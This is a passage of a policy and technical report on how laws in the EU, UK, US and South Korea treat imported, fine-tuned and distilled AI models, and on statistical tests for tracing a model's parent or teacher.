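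The rule on synthetic data doesn't depend on who ran the teacher, so it would seem to cover answers bought or extracted from a competitor. The compute involved is small, however. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, since the other four in the formula are for learning from it. The top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together is 400 billion tokens. If Claude used 100 billion weights per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, producing those tokens would have taken 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the systemic-risk level.

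There is a reasonable argument for leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. A student acquires only part of what its teacher can do, and one teacher could have thousands of students, each of which would otherwise inherit the full 10²⁶ operations. But leaving it out makes compute a poor guide to the capabilities of distilled models. If a student turns out to be nearly as capable as its teacher, the Commission has to rely on its power to designate the student.

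### When the original developer stays out of Europe

B might never offer its model in the EU, but C could obtain it elsewhere, build it into a product and sell that product to Europeans. The Commission says that the model then reaches the EU market together with the product, and that B is the model's provider even if B took no part in the sale.

B can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", which includes ruling out the use of its model in products meant for the EU. If C uses the model in such a product anyway, C becomes the provider. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, has published some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. A business that put one of these models into a European product would probably breach the licence and take on the provider's duties.

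In theory, this closes the gap, because there is always a provider. But C would have to document the training of a model it didn't train, with no right to B's records. If C is honest about this, it probably can't comply, and the rule then in effect bans imports of models whose makers won't cooperate. If B hasn't excluded the EU, C is better off, but only because the duties fall on B, which may be hard for the Commission to reach.

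### What open-weight developers are excused from

Developers of open-weight models may not have to give importers much information. Unless a free and open-source model poses systemic risk, the Act excuses its provider from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. Lawmakers reasoned that publishing the weights and describing the architecture is already a form of openness. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

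A downloadable model qualifies only if its licence allows anyone to use, alter and pass on the model. The Commission rejects licences that demand a further agreement once a product has a certain number of users, which would rule out models under the new Chinese licences described in the House report. Kimi K2.5's attribution requirement is less clearly disqualifying, because the Commission generally accepts attribution as a condition.

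### Credit for a model that is already safe

Most providers of systemic-risk models are likely to show compliance through a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), allows a developer to do less work on a model that resembles one already judged safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains this with Anthropic's model families. If the company has demonstrated that the large Opus model is safe and puts similar safeguards on the smaller Sonnet, it needn't repeat everything for Sonnet.

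A developer has to show that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and that it has no known features or plausible new risk scenarios that make it more dangerous. The developer can then skip evaluation by independent outsiders, the six-monthly updates to its safety report, and publication of a summary. Drafts of the code called the reference model a "safe originator model", which suggested that the new model had to descend from it, but the final version doesn't require that.

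The important condition for an importer is how much it knows about the reference model. Samwald and colleagues presume that a developer knows enough about its own models. For another developer's model, it needs the weights and all the other information a full risk assessment would require. C has B's weights but not the other information. The reference model must also have been through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. So C can generally rely on B's safety work only if B did that work and shared it.

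Another clause makes European security rules depend on what foreign developers publish. The code doesn't require developers to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because thieves would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But each time B publishes stronger weights, the code stops requiring protection for more of A's models, even though A has changed nothing. DeepSeek's release threshold moves in the same way.

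### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This summer the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute levels or the treatment of modifiers.

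The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Euronews (2026) called the incidents the first test of the new powers in its headline, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to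 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

These inquiries concern American companies that run their best models on their own servers, where a recall could work. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw a model, Moonshot could take down its download page, but European companies would keep their copies. Most of these companies would be far below the one-third limit, so the Commission couldn't pursue them as providers of the model either.

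Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop ways to check figures such as training compute. The problem is worse with imported models, because the importer often can't check these figures and the records are in another country.

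### California and New York

The two American state laws closest to the EU's rules apply to far fewer models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper level. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release one and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

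New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made it similar to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main compute levels | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
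| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original model, so a derived model can be a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. C could therefore fine-tune the largest model with less compute than that and have no duties under the law. B would have duties if California could enforce the law against a foreign company.

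SB 53 has no rule on distillation, so it does not cover the student model in the example, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its training compute cost more than $5 million. That clause predates the amendments, so a developer has to check the amended definition before relying on the clause.

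The clause might not have covered the student anyway. In estimating one model's compute, the Commission's guidelines assume a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50% of that peak. At that rate, the student's own training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $3.4 million at an assumed price of $3 per hour. A price test also covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper.

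The 10²⁶ threshold misses some leading models that nobody distilled or imported. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Models below the threshold are not frontier models under California's definition, although Anthropic can still have duties because of any larger model it has trained. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold should cover more of the 2026 Claude models, but Kaplan didn't say how many.

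If a leading American developer can do this, Chinese developers with fewer chips presumably can too. A state law with this threshold could therefore miss both an imported model and a comparable domestic one. Neither state's definition depends on where a model was trained, unlike the bans on buying Chinese models for government use, which a later section covers.

### Personal data: does unlawful training taint later use?

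Some older laws might also reach an imported model by treating it as unlawful because of how it was made. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered this in Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's regulator had asked what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and someone then uses the model.

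The Board's answer depends on whether personal data remain in the model and who deploys it. If the data remain and the same company trains and deploys the model, regulators have to decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company deploys it, that company should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The assessment should be more thorough where the risks to people are greater.

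If the model is anonymous, the original breach doesn't make its later use unlawful. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, whether through attacks or ordinary questions, is insignificant. This is probably harder to show for downloadable weights, since an attacker can examine them without limits. A student model trained only on answers that contain no personal data might meet the standard even if its teacher doesn't, so distillation could prevent the original breach from making later use unlawful.

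The second case matters most for importers like Airbnb. The Board expects them to investigate the origins of a model they didn't build, which few other rules call for. But it doesn't expect certainty, and a company may not be able to investigate much further if it finds no ruling against the developer and only a vague description of the data.

The Opinion also covers only training that the GDPR made unlawful, so the result in Floridi's face-recognition case depends on who does the training. If a European company runs the project through its European business, the GDPR applies to the training wherever the computers are, and the imported system was trained unlawfully. If an independent foreign firm trains the system on its own country's citizens, the GDPR probably never applied, so there is no breach to carry over. Floridi's gap is therefore narrower than it looks for companies that send their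 own work abroad, but it remains open for companies that buy a system from an independent foreign firm.

### Copyright: Getty Images v Stability AI

Under English copyright law, it's unlawful to import an "infringing copy" for business purposes if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so making it in a country with weaker rules doesn't change its status.

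The picture agency Getty Images used this rule against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had also sued over the training, but it dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy, because making it had involved copying millions of Getty's pictures, which would have been unlawful if done in the UK.

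In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that a model is not an infringing copy if it doesn't store or reproduce the works and never has. Training on the pictures had changed the weights but had not stored the pictures in them. Getty won only limited trade mark claims, over early versions of the model that sometimes reproduced its watermarks.

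Under the judge's reading, UK law stops a business from importing pirated DVDs but not a model trained on them. She gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question in December 2025, so a higher court could overturn that reading. If Getty's interpretation prevailed, a company might be unable to import any model whose training would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, which could cover most of the large models in use.

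The ruling also depends on what the model's weights contain. A week later, in a case brought by the music rights organisation GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and it treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, but the English judge's reasoning allows for a similar result if a claimant can prove that a model stores the claimant's works. An importer with reason to believe this could then be liable in the UK, even if the developer had trained the model lawfully abroad.

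## Declaring and testing what a model was built from

An importer can't comply with a rule about a model's origins unless it knows those origins. The importer can rely on the developer's declaration or test the model for traces of a parent (a model whose weights the new model started from) or a teacher.

### Two fields in the EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the training summary that the AI Act requires. Two parts of the form concern other models.

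A provider that has modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name that model under "Model dependencies" and link to its summary if there is one. For example, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 3B names Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025. Mistral has until August 2027 to publish a summary for Mistral Small 3.1, because that model was on the market before summaries were required.

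Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had someone else create, to train on another model's outputs, including through distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. A developer that used Claude only to grade answers, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing, would therefore have to declare it. The provider names each general-purpose model it used that is available on the market. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it gives some information, with a general description of their training data if this is known and people need it to exercise their rights.

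The Commission says that information about distillation may help users and companies understand how others have used their data and models, and may prevent lock-in. These reasons concern competition and rights, and the form has no field for safety tests or safeguards. If Cursor filed a summary naming Kimi K2.5 as the parent of Composer 2, Cursor's customers would know which model to investigate, but not whether Moonshot had tested that model for dangerous abilities.

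### What providers don't have to declare

Most importers don't have to file the form, because their fine-tuning stays below the one-third limit. Airbnb could presumably run its customised versions of Qwen in Europe without publishing a summary for them. A company above the limit reports only the data it added and the name of the parent model.

The dependencies field covers only parent models "already placed on the Union market". If a company fine-tunes a model whose developer has excluded the EU, the wording doesn't require the company to name that model.

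Teacher models can also go unreported when their outputs reach a developer through a public dataset. A provider that trains on a public dataset reports it in section 2.1 of the form instead of section 2.5. The provider names the dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that kind of content, and otherwise describes it in general terms. A developer that trained on Nvidia's synthetic examples would name Nvidia's dataset, and readers would have to look it up to learn that Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote many of the answers.

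The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for its open model Apertus 1.5, shows how much a conscientious summary can leave out. The institute lists its large datasets one by one, including two from Nvidia, and links to code for preparing the data. It ticks "yes" for synthetic data but doesn't name any model that generated it. Under dependencies it enters "N/A", and it discloses only in an optional comment that the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, builds on Mistral's.

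The template also leaves out AI models that a provider used only to clean or enrich data, such as by writing image descriptions. A model can also learn from another model's outputs on the open web. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said that it trained the base version of V3 on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, but that the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3 could therefore have learned from OpenAI's models without DeepSeek querying them, and section 2.5 would not cover this.

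A provider also does not have to declare which models its teacher model learned from. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "None" under dependencies and says that the company generated synthetic data with its own models, including MiniMax-M2.7. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude. Both the summary and the accusation could be true, because if MiniMax trained M2.7 or an earlier model on Claude's answers and then used that model to teach M3, the form would require it to name only its own model.

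OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is also incomplete. The company names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, but doesn't name the "specialized internal and third-party models" it also lists. A reader can't tell who made the third-party models or whether they were on the market. If they were, OpenAI should have named them.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says it won't check whether a provider used specific content. Only a leak, a complaint or a technical test is therefore likely to reveal an undeclared teacher model.

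### The compliance record

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. One was a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary. None of the five was from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

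The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the count.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need one but had none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest count, autumn 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries has doubled since enforcement began, but the proportion of models covered has not improved. If each summary counts as one model, 39 of 59 models (66%) were covered in August and 80 of 126 (63%) are covered now. The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

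The Commission requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training content by the day the model enters the EU market. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published in December 2025, suggested that the large developers were in "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first while nobody could be fined. OpenAI's timing fits that explanation. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

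More Chinese developers have filed summaries since the summer. In August the lab had found one from only MiniMax, but it has since found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM are among the models that importers use most. They appear neither among the summaries the lab found nor among the 46 it lists as missing, so the list of missing summaries is probably too short.

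The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary with the method of Blankvoort and colleagues, which checks 242 points of form and content. Such a check can't reveal a false declaration. The lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) gives the part of MiniMax's summary on synthetic and other data 92.73% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. In that part, MiniMax ticks audio as a type of synthetic data it used for training, although it reports elsewhere in the form that it trained on no audio. MiniMax and OpenAI also use nearly identical sentences to describe the websites they crawled, which suggests that standard phrases are circulating among providers.

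Even a careful provider may not identify the model it built on. Hugging Face earned a B+ for SmolLM3-3B, but Blankvoort and colleagues report that the model was modified from an earlier one that the summary didn't identify. They assumed the earlier model predated the duty and didn't deduct points.

### California's disclosures and bills of materials

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data. It covers companies that substantially modify a model as well as those that build one, and fine-tuning can count if it materially changes what the model does. An importer far below the EU's one-third limit could therefore still have to publish a description in California. But because the law concerns datasets, a developer has to disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, but not which models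 generated the data.

For example, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers twelve headings and reports that some of the company's own datasets were "generated using synthetic distilled data". That data must have come from a teacher model, but Inflection doesn't name it, so readers can't tell whether it was Chinese or American.

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, gives more detail. It is modelled on the lists software companies use to find every product that contains a faulty piece of code. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has supported AI models since 2023, and SPDX, which has supported them since 2024. An entry can record a model's name, version, supplier, licence, file hash and parent models. If a researcher discovered a dangerous behaviour in Kimi K2.5, a bank with a bill of materials for each of its AI products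 could search for Kimi and find Composer 2 within minutes, provided that Cursor had listed Kimi as a parent model.

That proviso is the system's weakness. The company that fills in the list usually knows whether it is accurate, but the customer has to trust the company. A digital signature helps only partly, because it proves who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a company can still sign a false list. Like the EU template, a bill of materials also identifies the parent model without showing how safely its developer built it.

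### Comparing weights

Lineage tests don't depend on the developer's honesty. They differ mainly in what the tester needs.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | Who can usually run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | The weights of both models | Anyone, if both are open-weight |
| Similar answers | The ability to query both models | Anyone with accounts |
| Memorised training order | The parent's training data in order, and probabilities from the suspected model | The parent's developer |
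| Watermark | A teacher that marked its answers, and the secret key | The teacher's developer |

The strongest tests compare weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The method relies on the units inside a neural network layer having no natural order. If a developer swaps two units and rearranges their connections to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. Each unit's role depends on the random starting weights, so two independently trained models should not have their units in matching order, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

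The test works in three steps. The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit. The tester then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. Finally, the tester calculates how often a shuffled copy matches the other model at least as well as the original does:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

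If none of 999 shuffled copies matches as well, the p-value is 1/1000. This is the probability that two independent models would match at least this well.

Suppose we take one weight from each of three units, and the values are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in one model and 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2 in the other. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.94, and no other ordering gives a higher total. But three units have only six possible orderings, so the original order would give the highest total by chance one time in six. Real layers have thousands of units, so a match in the original order is overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

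Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 open-weight models, 210 pairs in all, and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. The tests still worked when a developer had fine-tuned one of the models for a long time. They don't require assumptions about the training data, so two developers who both trained on Wikipedia won't look related for that reason alone.

A company that wanted to hide a parent model could shuffle the units before publishing the weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that matches units by how they respond to the same text, then looks for agreement elsewhere in the layer. It can compare models with different layouts and find individual borrowed parts. For example, it showed which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when cutting it down to create Llama 3.2-3B. The test's scores are no longer exact p-values, but they behaved like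 them in the experiments.

### Comparing answers

Outsiders can't compare weights when a company keeps its version on its own servers, as Cursor does. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was built from another using only the models' answers. They gave the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. Because any two competent models will agree on many tokens, they compared that rate with how often the child matched unrelated control models.

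Suppose the pair's outputs match on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the most similar control model's outputs match the child's on 480. If the true rates were equal, chance would typically shift the difference by about 2.2 percentage points. The observed difference is 14 points, more than six times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation.

In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs that the method flagged as parent and child really were, and it found 80% to 90% of all such pairs. The models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K2.5. Two models may also agree unusually often for reasons other than descent, such as training on the same synthetic dataset, and good control models are hard to find when many developers use the same data.

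### Memorised order and watermarks

A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Memorization* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model was built from another. The parent model's developer takes passages from its training data, measures the probability the suspected model assigns to each one, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in the original training run. If the developer shuffled its data randomly, an independent model's probabilities cannot reflect that order, even if it trained on exactly the same passages.

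Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. But the tester needs a record of the training order, which Moonshot and Alibaba don't publish, so Moonshot could check with this method whether a company had built on Kimi, but that company's customers could not.

A watermark is a pattern that the teacher's developer adds deliberately. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens afresh at every position, and the model slightly favours green ones. A reader notices nothing, but the holder of the key can count. If half the vocabulary is green at each position, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, and the count G gives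 a score of

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

With 250 green tokens out of 400, z is (250 − 200)/10, or 5. Ordinary text would score that high about three times in ten million.

A student model trained on watermarked answers learns a weaker form of the same preference for green tokens. If 52% of its tokens are green, the tester needs about 15,600 tokens to reach the same score of 5. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected the effect with a p-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

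Testing for an inherited watermark is one of the few methods that can reveal a teacher rather than a parent, but a student's developer can remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so by rewriting the training answers or by counteracting the watermark's pattern when the student generates text. A positive result also doesn't prove misconduct, because the student's developer may have collected the watermarked answers from public web pages, as DeepSeek says it did with OpenAI answers that had no watermark.

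### Why distilled students are harder to identify

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. A student model, which is trained on a teacher model's answers, normally starts from its own random weights or from those of some other model. A weight comparison will then correctly show that the student did not start from its teacher's weights, but it will not detect that the student was trained on the teacher's answers. The student's developer may also have used several teachers and mixed their answers with other text, which weakens the student's resemblance to any one of them.

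*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case. The tester has the student's weights and can query each candidate teacher, but has no training data. The tester first trains a generator to produce artificial inputs that the student classifies with high confidence, on the theory that a student and its teacher share quirks on such inputs. The tester then feeds these inputs to the student and all the candidates, and picks the candidate whose outputs are closest to the student's.

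| Task | Candidates | Correct by guessing | Correct with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 25% | 87–89% |
| Larger image classifiers (ImageNet) | 3 | 33% | 75–79% |
| Image generators | 3 | 33% | 100% with the better score |

The perfect result on image generators came from ten published models, so it is relevant outside the laboratory. But it is partly due to how the models were trained, because the developers had distilled them on empty prompts and the tester used an empty prompt too.

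Picking the closest candidate always produces a name, even when the real teacher isn't on the list. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried a yes-or-no version of the test on the image generators, using 30 pairs, ten of them real. With 50 inputs, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "no".

The method fails when the teacher's influence is weak. When the teacher's term had less than half the weight in the classic loss function, the student could resemble an unrelated model with the same layout as much as it resembled its teacher. Shi and colleagues left tests on language models to future work, so their results can't show whether anyone could find Claude's influence in a MiniMax model, where distilled answers would be only a small part of the training.

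### Testing against 200 candidates

An importer that has no idea where a model came from may want to compare it with every well-known open model. This creates a statistical problem. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and the importer runs it against 200 unrelated candidates. The expected number of false alarms is

200 × 0.01 = 2

If 200 independent tests each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the true parent is also on the list, and the test detects true parents 90% of the time, the importer can expect an average of 2.9 flags. Only 0.9 of those would be correct, which is fewer than one in three.

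The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the importer divides 5% by 200 and flags a candidate only if its p-value is below 0.025%. This works whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction also makes the importer miss more true parents. Suppose the test's scores for unrelated models follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires a threshold of 2.33. If the test detects 90% of true parents at that threshold, their scores must average about 3.61. Raising the threshold to the corrected value of 3.48 reduces the expected number of false alarms from 2 to 0.05, but increases the share of true parents missed from 10% to about 45%.

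Correcting for the number of candidates matters less when the evidence is strong. For most of the fine-tuned models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸, and multiplying it by 200 for 200 candidates still gives only 2 × 10⁻⁶. An importer looking for the parent of a fine-tuned copy can therefore correct for hundreds of candidates and still have strong evidence. Evidence of distillation is usually weaker, so the same correction is more likely to leave it inconclusive. The yes-or-no test by Shi and colleagues used a threshold of 5%, which without correction would produce about ten false alarms among 200 unrelated teachers.

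The importer can reduce the problem by shortening the list of candidates before testing. A matching vocabulary, an unusual layout or a name left in network traffic, like the one that exposed Kimi in Composer 2, may narrow the list to one. The importer then needs no correction, as long as it didn't choose that candidate using the same similarity scores it is about to test.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

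In the summer of 2025, a claim about what a model was built from became a public dispute between Huawei and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies. Huawei had just published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on its own Ascend chips. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued in a paper posted on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B.

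HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer, which measures how widely they are spread. From the first layer to the last, the values for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match in shape. HonestAGI considered this far too high for independent models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had made key innovations in the architecture. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source work and said it had followed the licences. The code and the weights can have different origins, since a developer can run borrowed code on weights it trained from scratch.

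Critics of the method applied the same calculation to other models and found correlations above 0.8 between models from different developers. This is to be expected if the spread tends to change with depth in a similar way across many models, whatever their origin. For example, spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 3, 4 and 6 in another have a correlation of 0.99 simply because both rise. The method also reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, which discards the order of the units, the best evidence of a shared start.

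HonestAGI would have needed to compare many unrelated pairs of models to show how rare a correlation of 0.927 is, because the correlation is not itself a p-value. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu later alleged that colleagues had repackaged other companies' models, but offered nothing that outsiders could verify. The fingerprint evidence is too weak to establish whether Huawei copied Qwen or built the model independently.

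### South Korea's models "from scratch"

South Korea made a model's origin a condition of public support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop national AI models with state-funded computing power. The teams had to handle everything from design to initial training themselves, and could not just fine-tune a foreign model. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages.

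On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights, which make up a tiny part of each model and rescale the signals between layers.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Normalisation weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If one model's weights are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 and another's are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity is 0.987, even though one list is high where the other is low. Their correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, is −1. Other engineers made this objection within a day or so and found similarly high values for models that nobody thought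 were related.

Upstage responded with better evidence than a similarity score. At a public session on 2 January, it showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which let others follow the model's training from its random starting weights. Ko apologised the next day for making the claim without sufficient checks.

Critics compared the vision encoder in one of Naver Cloud's models, the part that converts images into a form the language model can use, with the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The two had a cosine similarity of 99.5% and a correlation of about 99%, so the objection that had cleared Upstage didn't apply. Naver acknowledged using the Qwen encoder, but argued that it was a standard component chosen for compatibility and that Naver had developed the core of the model itself.

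SK Telecom also faced questions because parts of its model's design and code resembled DeepSeek's. It replied that it had trained the weights from scratch.

On 15 January the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and that Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated. It found that Naver's model did not meet the independence requirement, and explained that a developer must at least initialise the weights and then train them itself. Teams could use published designs, but they could not use another developer's trained weights unless they reinitialised the weights and trained them again.

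The government could enforce this process rule because the teams were domestic, wanted its funding and had records to show. An importer seldom has such leverage over Moonshot or Alibaba. The ministry's minimum condition also covers only weights. A team could meet it by initialising its own model at random and then training it on millions of Qwen's answers, and the model would appear independent in a weight comparison.

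## Restricting foreign models and the copying of domestic ones

American officials can't make Moonshot or Alibaba open their training records, so they have concentrated on measures within their power. They can limit who in the United States may use a Chinese model, and they can make it harder for Chinese developers to distil American models. In the hypothetical chain, limits on use apply when C downloads B's model, and measures against distillation apply when B sends questions to A's model.

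### Government systems and contractors

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order doesn't cover models from other developers, such as Qwen and Kimi.

The No Adversarial AI Act would go further by barring federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, according to MeriTalk. MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* describes limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced the bill in June 2025 with its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. Congress still hadn't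 passed it when Moolenaar commented on the DeepSeek order.

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino want to extend the restriction to contractors. Their November report recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
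|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek's technology | Federal civilian agencies | Ordered in October |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies, for all adversary countries' models | Bill |
| Ban in contract work | Companies working for the government | Recommendation |
| Ban in high-risk critical infrastructure functions | Operators of power grids and similar systems | Recommendation |
| General ban | Everyone in the United States | Reported discussion only |

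A contractor could easily break such a rule by accident, for example by using Cursor's Composer 2 to write an agency's software just after its launch. The chairmen therefore also recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from.

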